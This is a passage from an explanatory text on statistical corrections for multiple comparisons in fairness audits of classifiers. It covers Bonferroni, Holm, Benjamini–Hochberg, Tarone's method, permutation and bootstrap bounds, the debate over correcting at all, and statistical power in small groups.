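So far, the example audit has compared only the largest race group with the smallest. A full audit involves many more comparisons, and each is another chance of a false positive.

### How comparisons multiply

Suppose the auditor picks one reference group for each attribute and compares every other group with it. Race then gives 4 comparisons, sex 1, education 2 and age 3, or 10 in total. Comparing every pair of groups within each attribute gives 10, 1, 3 and 6, or 20 in total. These totals are for accuracy alone, and they rise to 30 and 60 if the auditor also compares false positive and false negative rates.

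If the classifier is equally accurate for every group and each of m independent tests has exactly a 5% chance of a false positive, the probability of no false positives is 0.95^m, so the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95^m.

| Comparisons | Chance of at least one false positive | Expected number of false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 30 | 79% | 1.5 |
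| 60 | 95% | 3 |

The middle column is the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in a family of tests. A family is the set of comparisons over which the auditor wants to limit errors. Statisticians disagree about which comparisons belong in one family, and about whether to correct at all, but the correction procedures work the same way for any family.

The true rates in the example audit would be lower, because Fisher's test is conservative and the comparisons are not independent. For example, all four race comparisons with the largest group use that group's 240 people, so an unusually good result for them widens all four gaps. False positives therefore tend to occur together in the same audits, which leaves more audits with no false positives.

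### The gap between the best and worst groups

Some fairness software summarises results as the accuracy of the best group minus the accuracy of the worst. An auditor might report this single number to avoid multiple tests, but chance differences between groups can only push it above zero, because it is never negative and is zero only if all the groups tie.

The effect is large in small groups. If the classifier's true accuracy is 90% for every group in the example audit, the expected gap in measured accuracy between the best and worst of the five race groups is about 12 percentage points. If the 400 people are half women and half men, the expected gap between the sexes is only 2.4 points. An auditor who compared these gaps would wrongly conclude that the classifier is five times as unequal by race as by sex.

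Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising differences among groups, including the best-minus-worst gap, and found that all six overstate the true differences on average. In one simulation they split about 5,000 people into equal groups, varying the number of groups from 5 to 150. The overstatement grew as the number of groups increased and each group became smaller.

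For one of the six summaries, the variance of accuracy across groups, the overstatement has a simple formula:

expected variance of measured accuracies = variance of true accuracies + average sampling variance of the groups

A group's sampling variance is the square of the standard deviation given earlier for its size. It averages 0.0029 across the five race groups in the example audit at 90% true accuracy, so the measured accuracies would typically have a standard deviation of about 5.4 points even if true accuracy were the same in every group. An auditor can estimate the average sampling variance from the data and subtract it from the variance of the measured accuracies, reporting zero if the result is negative.

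Auditors often compute a confidence interval for the variance with the bootstrap. They draw many new samples from the test set, with replacement, and measure how much the result changes. This interval needs a further correction because each new sample adds its own chance variation to the variation already in the test set. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with the same true accuracy of 80%. In 1,000 simulations, the usual 95% bootstrap interval never contained the true variance of zero, even after they subtracted the sampling variance once. When they also subtracted the variation added by the bootstrap, the interval contained zero more than 99% of the time.

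The correction changed the conclusion for a real classifier that predicted whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000. The uncorrected intervals indicated that its true positive rate, the share of high earners it identified, differed by race and by age. The corrected intervals for both the race and age differences included zero.

A corrected variance shows how much accuracy differs among groups but not which groups have lower accuracy. To identify those groups, the auditor has to test the groups separately, with a stricter threshold for each test.

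### The Bonferroni correction

The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to set a stricter threshold. It divides alpha by the number of comparisons, m, and uses the result as the threshold for each comparison. For 10 comparisons and an alpha of 0.05, the threshold is 0.005.

The proof uses the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. If all m null hypotheses are true, each test has a probability of at most alpha / m of giving a false positive, so the probability of at least one false positive is at most m × alpha / m, which is alpha. If some of the gaps are real, fewer tests can give a false positive, so this bound is lower.

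The union bound holds whether or not the tests are independent. The sum counts an audit with two false positives twice, so it can be higher than the true probability but never lower. If the auditor knows that the tests are independent, they can use the slightly higher threshold 1 − (1 − alpha)^(1/m), which Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, attributes to Šidák. For 10 comparisons with alpha = 0.05, this threshold is 0.0051 instead of 0.005, so assuming independence makes almost no difference.

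In the example audit, the correction makes it very hard to establish a gap for the smallest group. Suppose the classifier had been right for only 7 of the 12 people, an accuracy of 58% against 90% for the largest group. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.0064, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.005, so this 32-point gap is not significant. With 6 of 12 correct, the p-value is 0.0010 and the gap is significant. But if the auditor compares every pair of groups on accuracy and both error rates, there are 60 comparisons, the threshold falls to 0.00083, and the gap with 6 of 12 correct is no longer significant.

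### Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

Holm's procedure also keeps the family-wise error rate at or below alpha, and it rejects every null hypothesis that Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with alpha / m, the next with alpha / (m − 1), and so on. The auditor stops at the first p-value above its threshold and rejects only the null hypotheses with p-values earlier in the order.

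Although the procedure relaxes the threshold after each rejection, the probability of making any false rejection stays at or below alpha. Suppose that t of the m null hypotheses are true. By the union bound, all t of their p-values are above alpha / t with probability at least 1 − alpha. In that case, when the procedure reaches the first true null hypothesis, at least t hypotheses remain, counting that one, so the threshold is at most alpha / t. The p-value is above the threshold, so the procedure stops before making any false rejection.

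The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It uses the same sorted list but compares the p-value in position i with i × alpha / m. The auditor finds the last p-value at or below its threshold and rejects its null hypothesis and all earlier ones in the list, including any whose p-values were above their own thresholds.

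The table applies the three procedures to an invented list of five p-values, with an alpha of 0.05.

| Position | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

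Bonferroni rejects only the first null hypothesis. Holm rejects the first two and stops at the third, because 0.031 is above 0.0167. Benjamini–Hochberg rejects the first four. The third p-value is above its threshold of 0.030, but the fourth is below its threshold of 0.040, and the procedure rejects every hypothesis up to the last one whose p-value is below its threshold.

Many studies report adjusted p-values instead of thresholds. An adjusted p-value is the smallest alpha at which the procedure would reject that null hypothesis, so a reader can compare it with 0.05. For the second comparison on the list, the adjusted p-value is 0.055 under Bonferroni (5 × 0.011), 0.044 under Holm (4 × 0.011) and 0.0275 under Benjamini–Hochberg (5 × 0.011 / 2). Under Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg, an adjusted p-value can change when other p-values on the list change, so it must be interpreted as part of the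 family.

Holm often yields few more significant results than Bonferroni, while Benjamini–Hochberg can yield many more. Hemerik tested 279 possible predictors of house prices in Ames, Iowa. The same 36 were significant under Bonferroni and Holm, and 58 were significant under Benjamini–Hochberg.

The larger number of significant results comes with a weaker guarantee. Controlling the family-wise error rate at 5% gives an auditor at least a 95% chance of reporting no false positives, whereas an auditor who controls the false discovery rate at 5% should expect some among many significant results. The 5% limits the average share of false positives among significant results over repeated audits, and the share in any one audit can be higher. Because the average is limited, the chance that half or more of the significant results are false is at most 10%. If no real gaps exist, every significant result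 is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate.

Unlike Bonferroni and Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg also needs an assumption about how the p-values depend on each other. Its guarantee holds if they are independent or positively dependent, in a sense that Hemerik defines precisely. The Benjamini–Yekutieli variant works under any dependence but has less power.

For the group of 12 with 7 correct predictions, the result could depend on the correction procedure. Its p-value of 0.0064 is above the Bonferroni threshold for 10 comparisons, 0.05 / 10, or 0.005. Holm would reject the null hypothesis only after rejecting at least three others, when the threshold rises to 0.05 / 7, or 0.0071. Benjamini–Hochberg would reject it if at least one other p-value were at or below 0.010.

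### A correction in an Alzheimer's study

*An interpretable multimodal ensemble assessment framework for Alzheimer's disease cognitive staging* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that uses brain scans and clinical records to sort people into cognitively normal, mildly impaired, and with Alzheimer's disease. The researchers compared its performance by age, sex and education. Its accuracy was 0.934 for people with a university education and 0.774 for those with a postgraduate education, a gap of 16 percentage points.

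They tested each pair of groups by permutation, a method explained below, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The only difference in the whole analysis that remained significant was between these two education groups in weighted F1 score. An F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases that the classifier finds, and the weighted version averages this over the three diagnoses. The scores were 0.933 and 0.767, a gap of 16.6 points. The accuracy gap between the same people was almost identical but not significant, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the groups differ in F1 score but not in accuracy.

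The published accuracies and confidence intervals fit 71 correct out of 76 people in the university group and 41 out of 53 in the postgraduate group. For these counts, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.015, which would be significant if this were the only comparison. But four education groups make six pairs, and the p-value is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0083 for six comparisons. Including the four pairs from the age and sex groups would lower the threshold further. Zhang and colleagues advise caution about the subgroup results because some education groups were small. They also suggest that accuracy may be lower in the postgraduate group because highly educated people can function well despite considerable brain disease, which makes the disease harder to recognise.

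### Tests that cannot reach the threshold

Corrections cause an additional problem for Fisher's test, which can produce only a few distinct p-values. Suppose an auditor compares groups of 5 and 45 people, and the classifier made two errors in total. The smallest possible p-value occurs when both errors fall in the group of 5, and it equals C(5, 2) / C(50, 2) = 10 / 1,225, or about 0.008. If this is one of eight comparisons, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.00625, so the test cannot reject the null hypothesis no matter where the errors fall.

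The same calculation works for other small groups. If the smaller group has n of the N people and the classifier makes x errors in total, where x is at most n, the smallest attainable p-value is C(n, x) / C(N, x), as *Identifying Higher-order Combinations of Binary Features* (2014) explains. An auditor can calculate this from the group sizes and the total number of errors, without knowing how the errors are split between the groups.

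Other exact tests have a similar limit. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish four kinds of skin lesion and tested it on smartphone photographs. They trained it five times with different random seeds and compared its performance on female and male patients each time. The F1 score averaged over the four kinds of lesion was 8.5 points higher for female patients.

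The exact Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the five pairs of scores uses the signs of the five differences and the order of their sizes. If sex made no difference, each sign would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so all 2^5 = 32 patterns of signs would be equally likely. The two most extreme patterns are all positive and all negative, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, which is the value the test gave. Even without any correction, the test could not have found a significant difference at the 0.05 level, however large the difference.

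A paired t-test, which assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution, gave a p-value of 0.0153 for the same scores. Shakir and colleagues compared four performance measures, and Holm's correction raised the p-value to 0.0613. They therefore described the difference as observed rather than established. Under Holm's correction, the smallest of four p-values from the exact test could have reached significance only with at least eight training runs. More runs would show whether the difference persists when the classifier is retrained, but they would not show whether it would appear in a new sample of people, because they add no patients.

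### Tarone's method

In 1990 Robert Tarone proposed a correction in which tests that cannot reach significance do not make the threshold stricter for the others. Such tests cannot give false positives, so they add nothing to the family-wise error rate. *Significant Subgraph Mining with Multiple Testing Correction* (2014) uses this fact to leave them out of the Bonferroni count.

The count and the threshold depend on each other. *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data* (Zhu and Guo, 2017) describes Tarone's solution. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the auditor counts the tests whose smallest attainable p-value is at most alpha / k, and stops at the first k for which this count is at most k. The auditor then uses alpha / k as the threshold for every test. At most k tests can give a false positive, each with a probability of at most alpha / k, so by the union bound the probability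 of any false positive is again at most alpha.

Suppose an auditor makes eight comparisons, each between a group of 5 people and a group of 45. The classifier made one error in total in five of the comparisons and two in the other three. With one error, the smallest attainable p-value is 5/50, or 0.10, so those five tests could never be significant, even at 0.05. With two errors, the smallest attainable p-value is 0.008.

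| k | alpha / k | Tests that could reach it | Stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 3 | No |
| 2 | 0.025 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 0.0167 | 3 | Yes |

With three comparisons, the significance threshold is 0.0167 instead of 0.00625. If both errors in one comparison fall in the group of 5, the p-value of 0.008 is now significant.

Tarone's method would not help with the ten main comparisons in the example audit if all of them could reach a p-value of 0.005, as the comparison with the group of 12 can. It helps when the auditor divides people more finely. Splitting the four smaller race groups by sex, education and age gives 96 subgroups with 160 people in total. Suppose the auditor compares each with the largest race group, where the classifier made 24 errors. The p-value for a subgroup of one person is 0.10 even if the classifier is wrong about that person, and for a subgroup of two it is never below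 0.009. At most 53 subgroups can have three or more people, so Tarone's method would divide alpha by at most 53 instead of 96.

Researchers have widely adopted the method for pattern searches in databases, where the number of possible combinations can be enormous. *Statistically Significant Pattern Mining with Ordinal Utility* (2020) describes a series of these uses.

With this method, a stricter alpha can sometimes produce more rejections. Suppose two tests have smallest attainable p-values of 0.008 and 0.04, and the first test gives a p-value of 0.03. At an alpha of 0.05, both tests could be significant without a correction, so k is 2, the threshold is 0.025 and the auditor rejects nothing. At an alpha of 0.035, only the first test could be significant, so k is 1, the threshold is 0.035 and the auditor rejects the first null hypothesis. Hommel and Krummenauer, and separately Roth, modified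 the method to remove this inconsistency.

Zhu and Guo went further by using every p-value that each test can produce, not only the smallest. To adjust a p-value p, the auditor calculates each test's probability of producing a p-value of p or less if its null hypothesis is true, then adds these probabilities across the family. In the example of eight comparisons with a p-value of 0.008, the probability is 0.008 for each of the three tests with two errors and zero for each of the five tests with one. The adjusted p-value is therefore 0.024, compared with 0.065 under Bonferroni. Zhu and Guo proved that their procedure controls the family-wise error rate under any dependence and rejects every null hypothesis that Tarone's method rejects. They also adapted Holm's procedure in the same way.

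### Shuffling the results when groups overlap

The Bonferroni correction allows for the worst case, in which false positives never coincide. In an audit they often do, because the same people appear in several comparisons. If most of the people over 65 in a test set are women, for example, a chance excess of errors among older women widens the gaps for both age and sex. In the extreme case where ten tests are identical, the chance of any false positive at the 0.05 level is still 5%, and Bonferroni would needlessly cut it to 0.5%.

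A permutation test can account for the overlap. The auditor lists the 400 people with their four attributes and a column showing whether the classifier was right about each one, then shuffles this column, leaving the attributes in place. Each person keeps the same combination of race, sex, education and age, so the groups overlap exactly as before, but shuffling removes any link between the attributes and accuracy. After each of several thousand shuffles, the auditor calculates all ten gaps and records the largest. If the largest gap in the real data exceeds 95% of the recorded ones, it is significant at the 0.05 level after correction for all ten comparisons.

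The gaps need to be on a common scale first. Otherwise, the smallest group would produce the largest raw gap in many of the shuffles, and a real gap of 8 points between men and women could go unnoticed. The auditor can divide each gap by its standard deviation, or record the smallest p-value in each shuffle instead of the largest gap. Hemerik notes that such resampling methods can have more power than Bonferroni or Holm when the p-values are positively dependent.

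*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) uses permutation to search for groups on which a model performs badly. The test is valid if the people in the test set are independent and, under the null hypothesis, the model's performance is unrelated to group. Age is harder to search because an auditor can split people into younger and older at any age, and each possible cut-off is another comparison. Debelak offers an alternative that tests all the cut-offs at once. It sorts people by age and keeps a running total of each prediction error minus the average error. If errors are unrelated to age, the total fluctuates around zero, and statistical theory gives the probability that it ever reaches a given distance from zero.

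Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) object in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* that permutation assumes identical distributions in all groups, which is stronger than assuming equal averages. This matters little for a single comparison of accuracy, because each prediction is either right or wrong, so two groups with the same true accuracy also have the same distribution. It matters more when one shuffle covers several attributes, because shuffling removes every gap at once. To test for a sex gap, the auditor needs shuffled data in which only that gap is zero, but if the classifier is less accurate for one race, shuffling removes the race gap too. A significant result is then good evidence that some gap exists but weaker evidence about which one.

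### Simultaneous bounds and false flags

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap instead, which does not assume that the groups are equal. For each group, they calculate a disparity, which is the group's average on a measure such as accuracy minus a target such as the average for everyone. They resample the test set with replacement and measure how far each group's disparity moves from its original value. They record the largest movement across all the groups and repeat this, typically 500 times in their experiments. The 95th percentile of these largest movements is a margin of error that holds for all the groups together with about 95% probability. Because every group's movement comes from the same resampled people, the margin reflects how the groups overlap.

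Small groups can also cause trouble here, because their disparities move so much that they would determine the margin for every other group. Cherian and Candès first reduced their influence by multiplying each movement by roughly the square of the group's share of the test set, but this made the bounds for small groups too wide to be useful. Their final version adjusts the scale by group size, with a floor for groups below a chosen share, such as 1% of the test set. With a 1% threshold, the floor would not apply to the smallest race group in the example audit, which makes up 3%, but it would apply to a subgroup of three people.

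The 95% guarantee also relies on a large sample. In simulations with a target of 90%, the adjusted bounds held for all groups at once in 84.5% of trials with 400 people, the size of the example audit, and in 88% with 1,600. The groups in these simulations were ranges of a numerical variable, not demographic groups, but the shortfall suggests that in an audit of a few hundred people, the bounds may hold less often than the stated level.

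Cherian and Candès control the family-wise error rate when certifying that a classifier performs adequately for certain groups, because a false certificate could leave people exposed to a bad classifier. To flag groups for which it performs badly, they control the false discovery rate instead, because they consider a false flag less harmful. They also show that in large samples the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid for overlapping groups if the measure is a yes-or-no outcome such as right or wrong, the target is known in advance, and no group is vanishingly small.

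The flagging method was applied to the COMPAS data to test groups defined by combinations of race, sex and age. It was set to flag groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above the average, with a false discovery rate of up to 10%. It flagged younger Black defendants but also nearly every subgroup of defendants under 25, a pattern that ProPublica's comparison by race could not have shown.

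Tang and colleagues address the same two tasks without resampling. They use empirical likelihood, which gives each person in the test set a weight. To test whether the disparities are zero, the method finds the most nearly equal weights that make them exactly zero. The more unequal these weights are, the worse the data fit the null hypothesis. In large samples a measure of this inequality follows a chi-square distribution, which gives a p-value, and Benjamini–Hochberg then limits the share of flags that are false. In their simulations the confidence intervals came closer to their stated level than bootstrap intervals did, and the calculation was several orders of magnitude faster. On the COMPAS data, the method flagged Black men under 25 for a higher-than-average rate of high-risk predictions, which is a difference in selection rates rather than accuracy.

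Neither method suits a group as small as 12. If the classifier is right about all 12 people, which can easily happen by chance, every bootstrap sample also has 100% accuracy, so the bootstrap estimates the group's sampling error as zero. Empirical likelihood also fails in this case, because no set of positive weights on 12 correct predictions can lower the group's accuracy to 90%. Fisher's test still gives a valid p-value, which the auditor can correct with Holm's procedure or Tarone's method.

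## Whether an audit should correct for multiple comparisons

The argument for correction is that an audit with many comparisons will probably produce some false positives. Each one is a false report to a developer, a regulator or the public that a classifier serves some group worse, and that does harm. The auditor should therefore limit the chance of any false positive across the whole audit, not only in each test. Statisticians have disputed every step of this argument for more than thirty years.

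### Whether chance is a serious explanation

The 40% chance of a false positive in ten comparisons assumes that the classifier is equally accurate for every group. Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, called this kind of assumption the universal null hypothesis. He objected that it makes chance the first explanation for whatever the data show, although empirical research assumes that nature follows regular laws. His objection is somewhat persuasive for an audit, because exactly equal accuracy across five race groups would be surprising.

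Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, replies that two true null hypotheses are enough to roughly double the chance of a false positive, so the problem doesn't depend on all of them being true. Even if every gap is real, random variation can distort its measured size and sometimes reverse its direction. If the true accuracies in the example audit were 89% for the smallest group and 90% for the largest, a result of 7 correct out of 12 might count as a correct detection, but it would suggest a gap of 32 points when the true gap is 1 point.

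### What a missed gap costs

With a stricter threshold, an audit also misses more real gaps. Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, gives the example of a patient with high creatine kinase, a sign of a heart attack, who would go untreated if a doctor dismissed the result because of a correction for the number of tests.

Frane answers that researchers should get their power from larger samples rather than looser thresholds. That is good advice for someone planning a trial, but an auditor often can't follow it. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (Subasi and Chudziak, 2026) audited a classifier that screens TikTok videos for child safety, comparing its false positive rates by language on a published test set of 790 clips. The smallest group, clips whose language the software could not identify, included only 12 safe clips, and the test set was fixed, so no more could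 be added.

Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, argue that the Bonferroni correction makes sense only if everyone with a stake in the result agrees that real effects are very rare and that false positives are so much more harmful than misses that a power of a few percent is acceptable. They also criticize never correcting, especially in large searches, where nobody can intuit how many striking results chance would produce. Greenland (2021), in *Analysis goals, error-cost sensitivity, and analysis hacking*, adds that the right adjustment is extremely sensitive to how harmful each kind of error is, so people with different stakes will inevitably disagree about it.

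### Which claim needs the correction

An auditor might claim that the classifier is less accurate for at least one group, or that it is less accurate for the group of 12. Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, argues that only the first kind of claim needs a correction, because ten comparisons give it ten chances to be wrong. The claim about the group of 12 depends on one test, whose false positive rate stays at 5% however many other groups the auditor examines. Rubin therefore thinks it is inconsistent, and a waste of statistical power, to correct for ten comparisons and then report on each group separately.

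Perneger had gone further and claimed that corrected tests support only the "at least one" conclusion, like a lab report that some of a patient's results are abnormal without saying which. Frane points out that this is wrong. The Bonferroni limit holds even when some of the gaps are real, so the auditor can name the groups. But Frane shows only that correction allows claims about particular groups, while Rubin argues that such claims don't need it.

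Rubin's arithmetic is right for an audit that reports all ten results with equal prominence. But many audits lead with whichever group turned out significant. If the classifier is equally accurate for everyone, the chance of leading with a false difference can be as high as 40%, because the auditor did not pick the group before seeing the data. An audit that fails a classifier over any one significant gap has the same problem. Perneger compares this to a factory that takes 20 samples from one lot of light bulbs and rejects the lot if any sample has too many defects. The factory would reject too many good lots, and a correction would fix this. He also accepts correction when researchers repeat one test across age, sex or income groups with no prior reason to expect a difference, which is close to what a routine audit does. However, he thinks a plain description of the tests would serve readers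 just as well.

### Comparing the costs

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) scores auditing methods on two measures, the false discovery rate and the average share of real violations missed. To trade one against the other, an auditor has to decide how serious a false alarm is compared with a missed violation.

Suppose the largest group in the example audit has a true accuracy of 90%, and the smallest group has either the same accuracy or 60%. For simplicity, hold the largest group's errors at 24. At a threshold of 0.05, Fisher's test finds a significant difference if there are at least 4 errors among the 12 people in the smallest group. This happens 77% of the time when there is a 30-point gap and 2.6% of the time when there is no gap. At 0.005, the Bonferroni threshold for ten comparisons, the test requires at least 6 errors, and the two rates fall to 33% and 0.05%.

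Let g be the probability that the gap exists, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm. Then

expected cost = g × (1 − power) × M + (1 − g) × false positive rate × F

The costs below are invented, in units of one investigation.

| Probability of the gap | Cost of a missed gap | Cost of a false alarm | Expected cost at 0.05 | Expected cost at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
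| 10% | 10 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1 | 0.028 | 0.007 |

In the top row, a false alarm leads only to an investigation, while a missed gap leaves a group with a bad classifier, so the looser threshold is clearly better. At a 10% probability, it remains better until a false alarm is nearly twice as harmful as a missed gap.

In the middle row, the developer responds to a flag by retuning the classifier without checking that the gap is real, and the change makes the classifier less accurate for the largest group, which has twenty times as many people as the flagged group. The stricter threshold is then better. It is also better in the bottom row, where only one in a thousand of the subgroups the auditor searches has such a gap.

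The formula does not include the number of comparisons. If each missed gap and each false alarm causes a separate loss, the losses from ten comparisons add up, and the best threshold for each comparison is the same as if it were the only one. The number does matter if longer lists contain less plausible gaps, as in the bottom row. It also matters if one significant result is enough to withdraw the classifier, because each added comparison is then another chance to withdraw it wrongly.

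A missed gap harms members of the group, while a false alarm usually costs the developer money. Greenland and Hofman advise readers of a dispute about corrections to ask who gains from each recommendation. A developer who insists on Bonferroni is in effect asking the group to bear more of the risk, because the correction reduces false alarms by making missed gaps more likely.

### Incentives for developers

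With a Bonferroni correction, a developer can make an accuracy gap non-significant by testing more groups. Going from 10 comparisons to 60 is enough to make a 40-point gap for the group of 12 non-significant, even if the extra 50 are irrelevant, such as comparisons by birth month.

Collecting less data has a similar effect. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, analyse this incentive for subgroups defined by several attributes at once, which are often tiny. They ask whether accuracy reaches some level c in every group, instead of whether the groups are equal. Their "optimist" presumes that it does until the data show otherwise, and their "pessimist" presumes that some group falls short. For each group with measured accuracy m and n people, they calculate the range

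m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m) / n)

The optimist's score for the classifier is the lowest upper end among the groups, and the pessimist's score is the lowest lower end.

In the example audit, the range is 54.5% to 95.5% for the smallest group and 86.8% to 93.2% for the largest. For these two groups, the pessimist's score is 54.5% and the optimist's is 93.2%. The largest group determines the optimist's score, so the 75% accuracy in the smallest group has no effect on it. If the developer tests 48 people from the smallest group and the classifier is again right for 75% of them, the optimist's score falls to about 85% and the pessimist's rises to about 65%. Under the optimist's rule, the developer would therefore have scored higher without the larger test.

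Himmelreich and colleagues checked whether this happens in practice. On 18 standard datasets, they retrained a model with 10%, 20% and so on up to all of the data from the group that determined the score. The optimist's score tended to rise with more data, because the data also made the model more accurate for that group. This somewhat eases the concern about developers who are still training a classifier, but it doesn't apply to a developer who has finished training and is deciding how many people to test.

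They found a clearer problem with a measure by Kearns and colleagues that multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the data. A 70-point gap counts as 0.7 points if the group makes up 1% of the data and as 14 points if it makes up 20%. In most of their experiments, adding people from a small group made the classifier look less fair.

The pessimist's rule also removes the incentive to pad the list of groups, because the classifier is certified only if every group passes, so adding groups makes certification harder. The rule needs no correction for multiple comparisons. If one group truly falls short, the classifier can be falsely certified only if that group passes its own test by mistake, and the probability of that is at most 5%, however many other groups are tested.

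The drawback is that small groups can block certification indefinitely. This isn't apparent from the formula above, because its range shrinks to exactly 100% when 12 out of 12 people are classified correctly, while an exact calculation gives a lower bound of 78%. To certify 85% accuracy, a developer would need at least 19 people from the group, all classified correctly.

### The choice of family

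Suppose again that the classifier is right for 7 of the 12 people in the smallest group, which gives a p-value of 0.0064.

| Family | Comparisons | Bonferroni threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, accuracy only | 4 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| All four attributes, accuracy only | 10 | 0.005 | No |
| Race, accuracy and both error rates | 12 | 0.0042 | No |
| The whole audit | 30 | 0.0017 | No |

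The data are the same in every row. Sjölander and Vansteelandt (2019), in *Frequentist versus Bayesian approaches to multiple testing*, argue that standard testing theory provides no way to distinguish a relevant family of comparisons from an irrelevant one. Greenland and Hofman agree that no abstract rule can settle the choice of family, but they see this as a reason to consider the purpose of the analysis. If a regulator will decide separately whether the classifier is acceptable on race, sex, education and age, the four race comparisons are a sensible family. If one significant gap anywhere will fail the classifier, the family is every comparison in the audit.

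In the TikTok audit, the significance of one result depended on which comparisons were corrected together. The classifier uses only the first 64 word fragments of a clip's speech and on-screen text. Subasi and Chudziak found that the median Vietnamese clip kept 57% of its text and the median English clip 76%. The p-value for this difference was 0.014, and Holm's correction over four comparisons of the text raised it to 0.042, just under the significance threshold. Their audit also included six comparisons of error rates, none of them significant even before correction. Correcting for one of these along with the original four would have raised the adjusted p-value to 0.056, and correcting for all ten together would have raised it to 0.126.

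In the Third Circuit's *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works LLC* (2017), a US age discrimination case about layoffs, the parties disputed how many comparisons to count. The workers' expert, Michael Campion, found that employees over 45, 50 and 55 were more likely to lose their jobs than younger ones. The company's expert counted five age groups and set the significance threshold at 0.01, which made the results non-significant. Campion replied that he had tested only four. The company's expert had added workers aged 60 and over, a group with 14 layoffs and little chance of producing a significant result.

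The trial court excluded Campion's analysis, calling it "data-snooping, plain and simple". The appeals court sent the question back, holding that a missing correction usually affects how much weight the evidence deserves, not whether a jury may hear it. The age groups were nested, since everyone over 55 is over 45. This overlap makes Bonferroni too strict here, but it also undermines Campion's argument that finding significance at several cut-offs was like replicating a result in different samples.

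### Practical compromises

The most common compromise is to name a few comparisons in advance, correct for those, and label everything else exploratory. Wang recommends this for fairness audits and adds that exploratory findings need replication or further evidence before anyone makes a high-stakes claim. Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths* that a researcher who runs only one test may still have a multiple comparisons problem if different data would have led to a different test. Naming comparisons in advance also deals with this problem, which no correction can fix because nobody can count the tests the researcher would have run.

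*Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes how people can hide unfairness through their choice of groups or metrics, and recommends fixing the sensitive categories beforehand on the basis of hypotheses, principles and regulations. Even then, a developer who chooses the categories can leave out the group most likely to show a gap, so the regulator or an independent auditor should choose them.

Another approach is to run one overall test for each attribute and compare individual groups only if that test is significant. This can hide a gap in a small group. Suppose the classifier is wrong for 4 of the 12 people in the smallest race group and for about 10% of everyone else. Comparing the smallest group directly with the largest gives a p-value of 0.032. A chi-square test across all five groups gives about 0.16, so the auditor would stop there, although the approximation is rough with so few expected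 errors. The method also protects against false positives less than it appears to. If one real gap makes the overall test significant, uncorrected comparisons of the other three groups with the largest could still produce a false positive up to about 14% of the time.

Such a rule would have ended the analysis in Karlo at once, because the comparison of all workers over 40 with younger workers was not significant, according to Schachtman Law, a legal commentary site. The Third Circuit held that the law protects individuals, so good treatment of workers in their forties could not excuse harm to those in their fifties. Three other federal appeals courts had ruled the other way.

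An auditor can also report raw and adjusted p-values side by side, with the number of comparisons and the reason for grouping them into one family. Readers who weigh false alarms and missed disparities differently can then apply their own thresholds. This works well for a published study, but a regulator has to pass or fail the classifier. If nobody has agreed in advance which set of p-values decides the result, the developer will cite the adjusted ones and the classifier's critics will cite the raw ones.

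## Statistical power in small groups

A test's power to detect an accuracy gap depends on the size of the gap, the number of people in each group and the significance level. A stricter significance level makes an audit miss more real gaps, but a test on a very small group will probably miss them at any common level.

Suppose the classifier's true accuracy is 90% for the largest race group in the example audit and 75% for the smallest, and again hold the largest group's errors at 24. Fisher's test is significant at a threshold of 0.05 only if there are at least 4 errors among the 12 people in the smallest group, and at the Bonferroni threshold of 0.005 only if there are at least 6. Each person has a 25% chance of a wrong prediction, so the binomial probability is 35% for 4 or more errors and 5% for 6 or more. An auditor who corrects for ten comparisons would therefore miss this 15-point gap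 in about 19 out of 20 audits.

| True accuracy in the smallest group | True gap | Power at 0.05 | Power at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 5 points | 9% | 0.5% |
| 75% | 15 points | 35% | 5% |
| 60% | 30 points | 77% | 33% |
| 50% | 40 points | 93% | 61% |

Researchers usually aim for at least 80% power. With 12 people, the test reaches that level only if the small group's true accuracy is about 59% or lower, a gap of 31 points. With the Bonferroni correction, the group's true accuracy would have to be about 42% or lower, a gap of 48 points.

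### The sample-size formula

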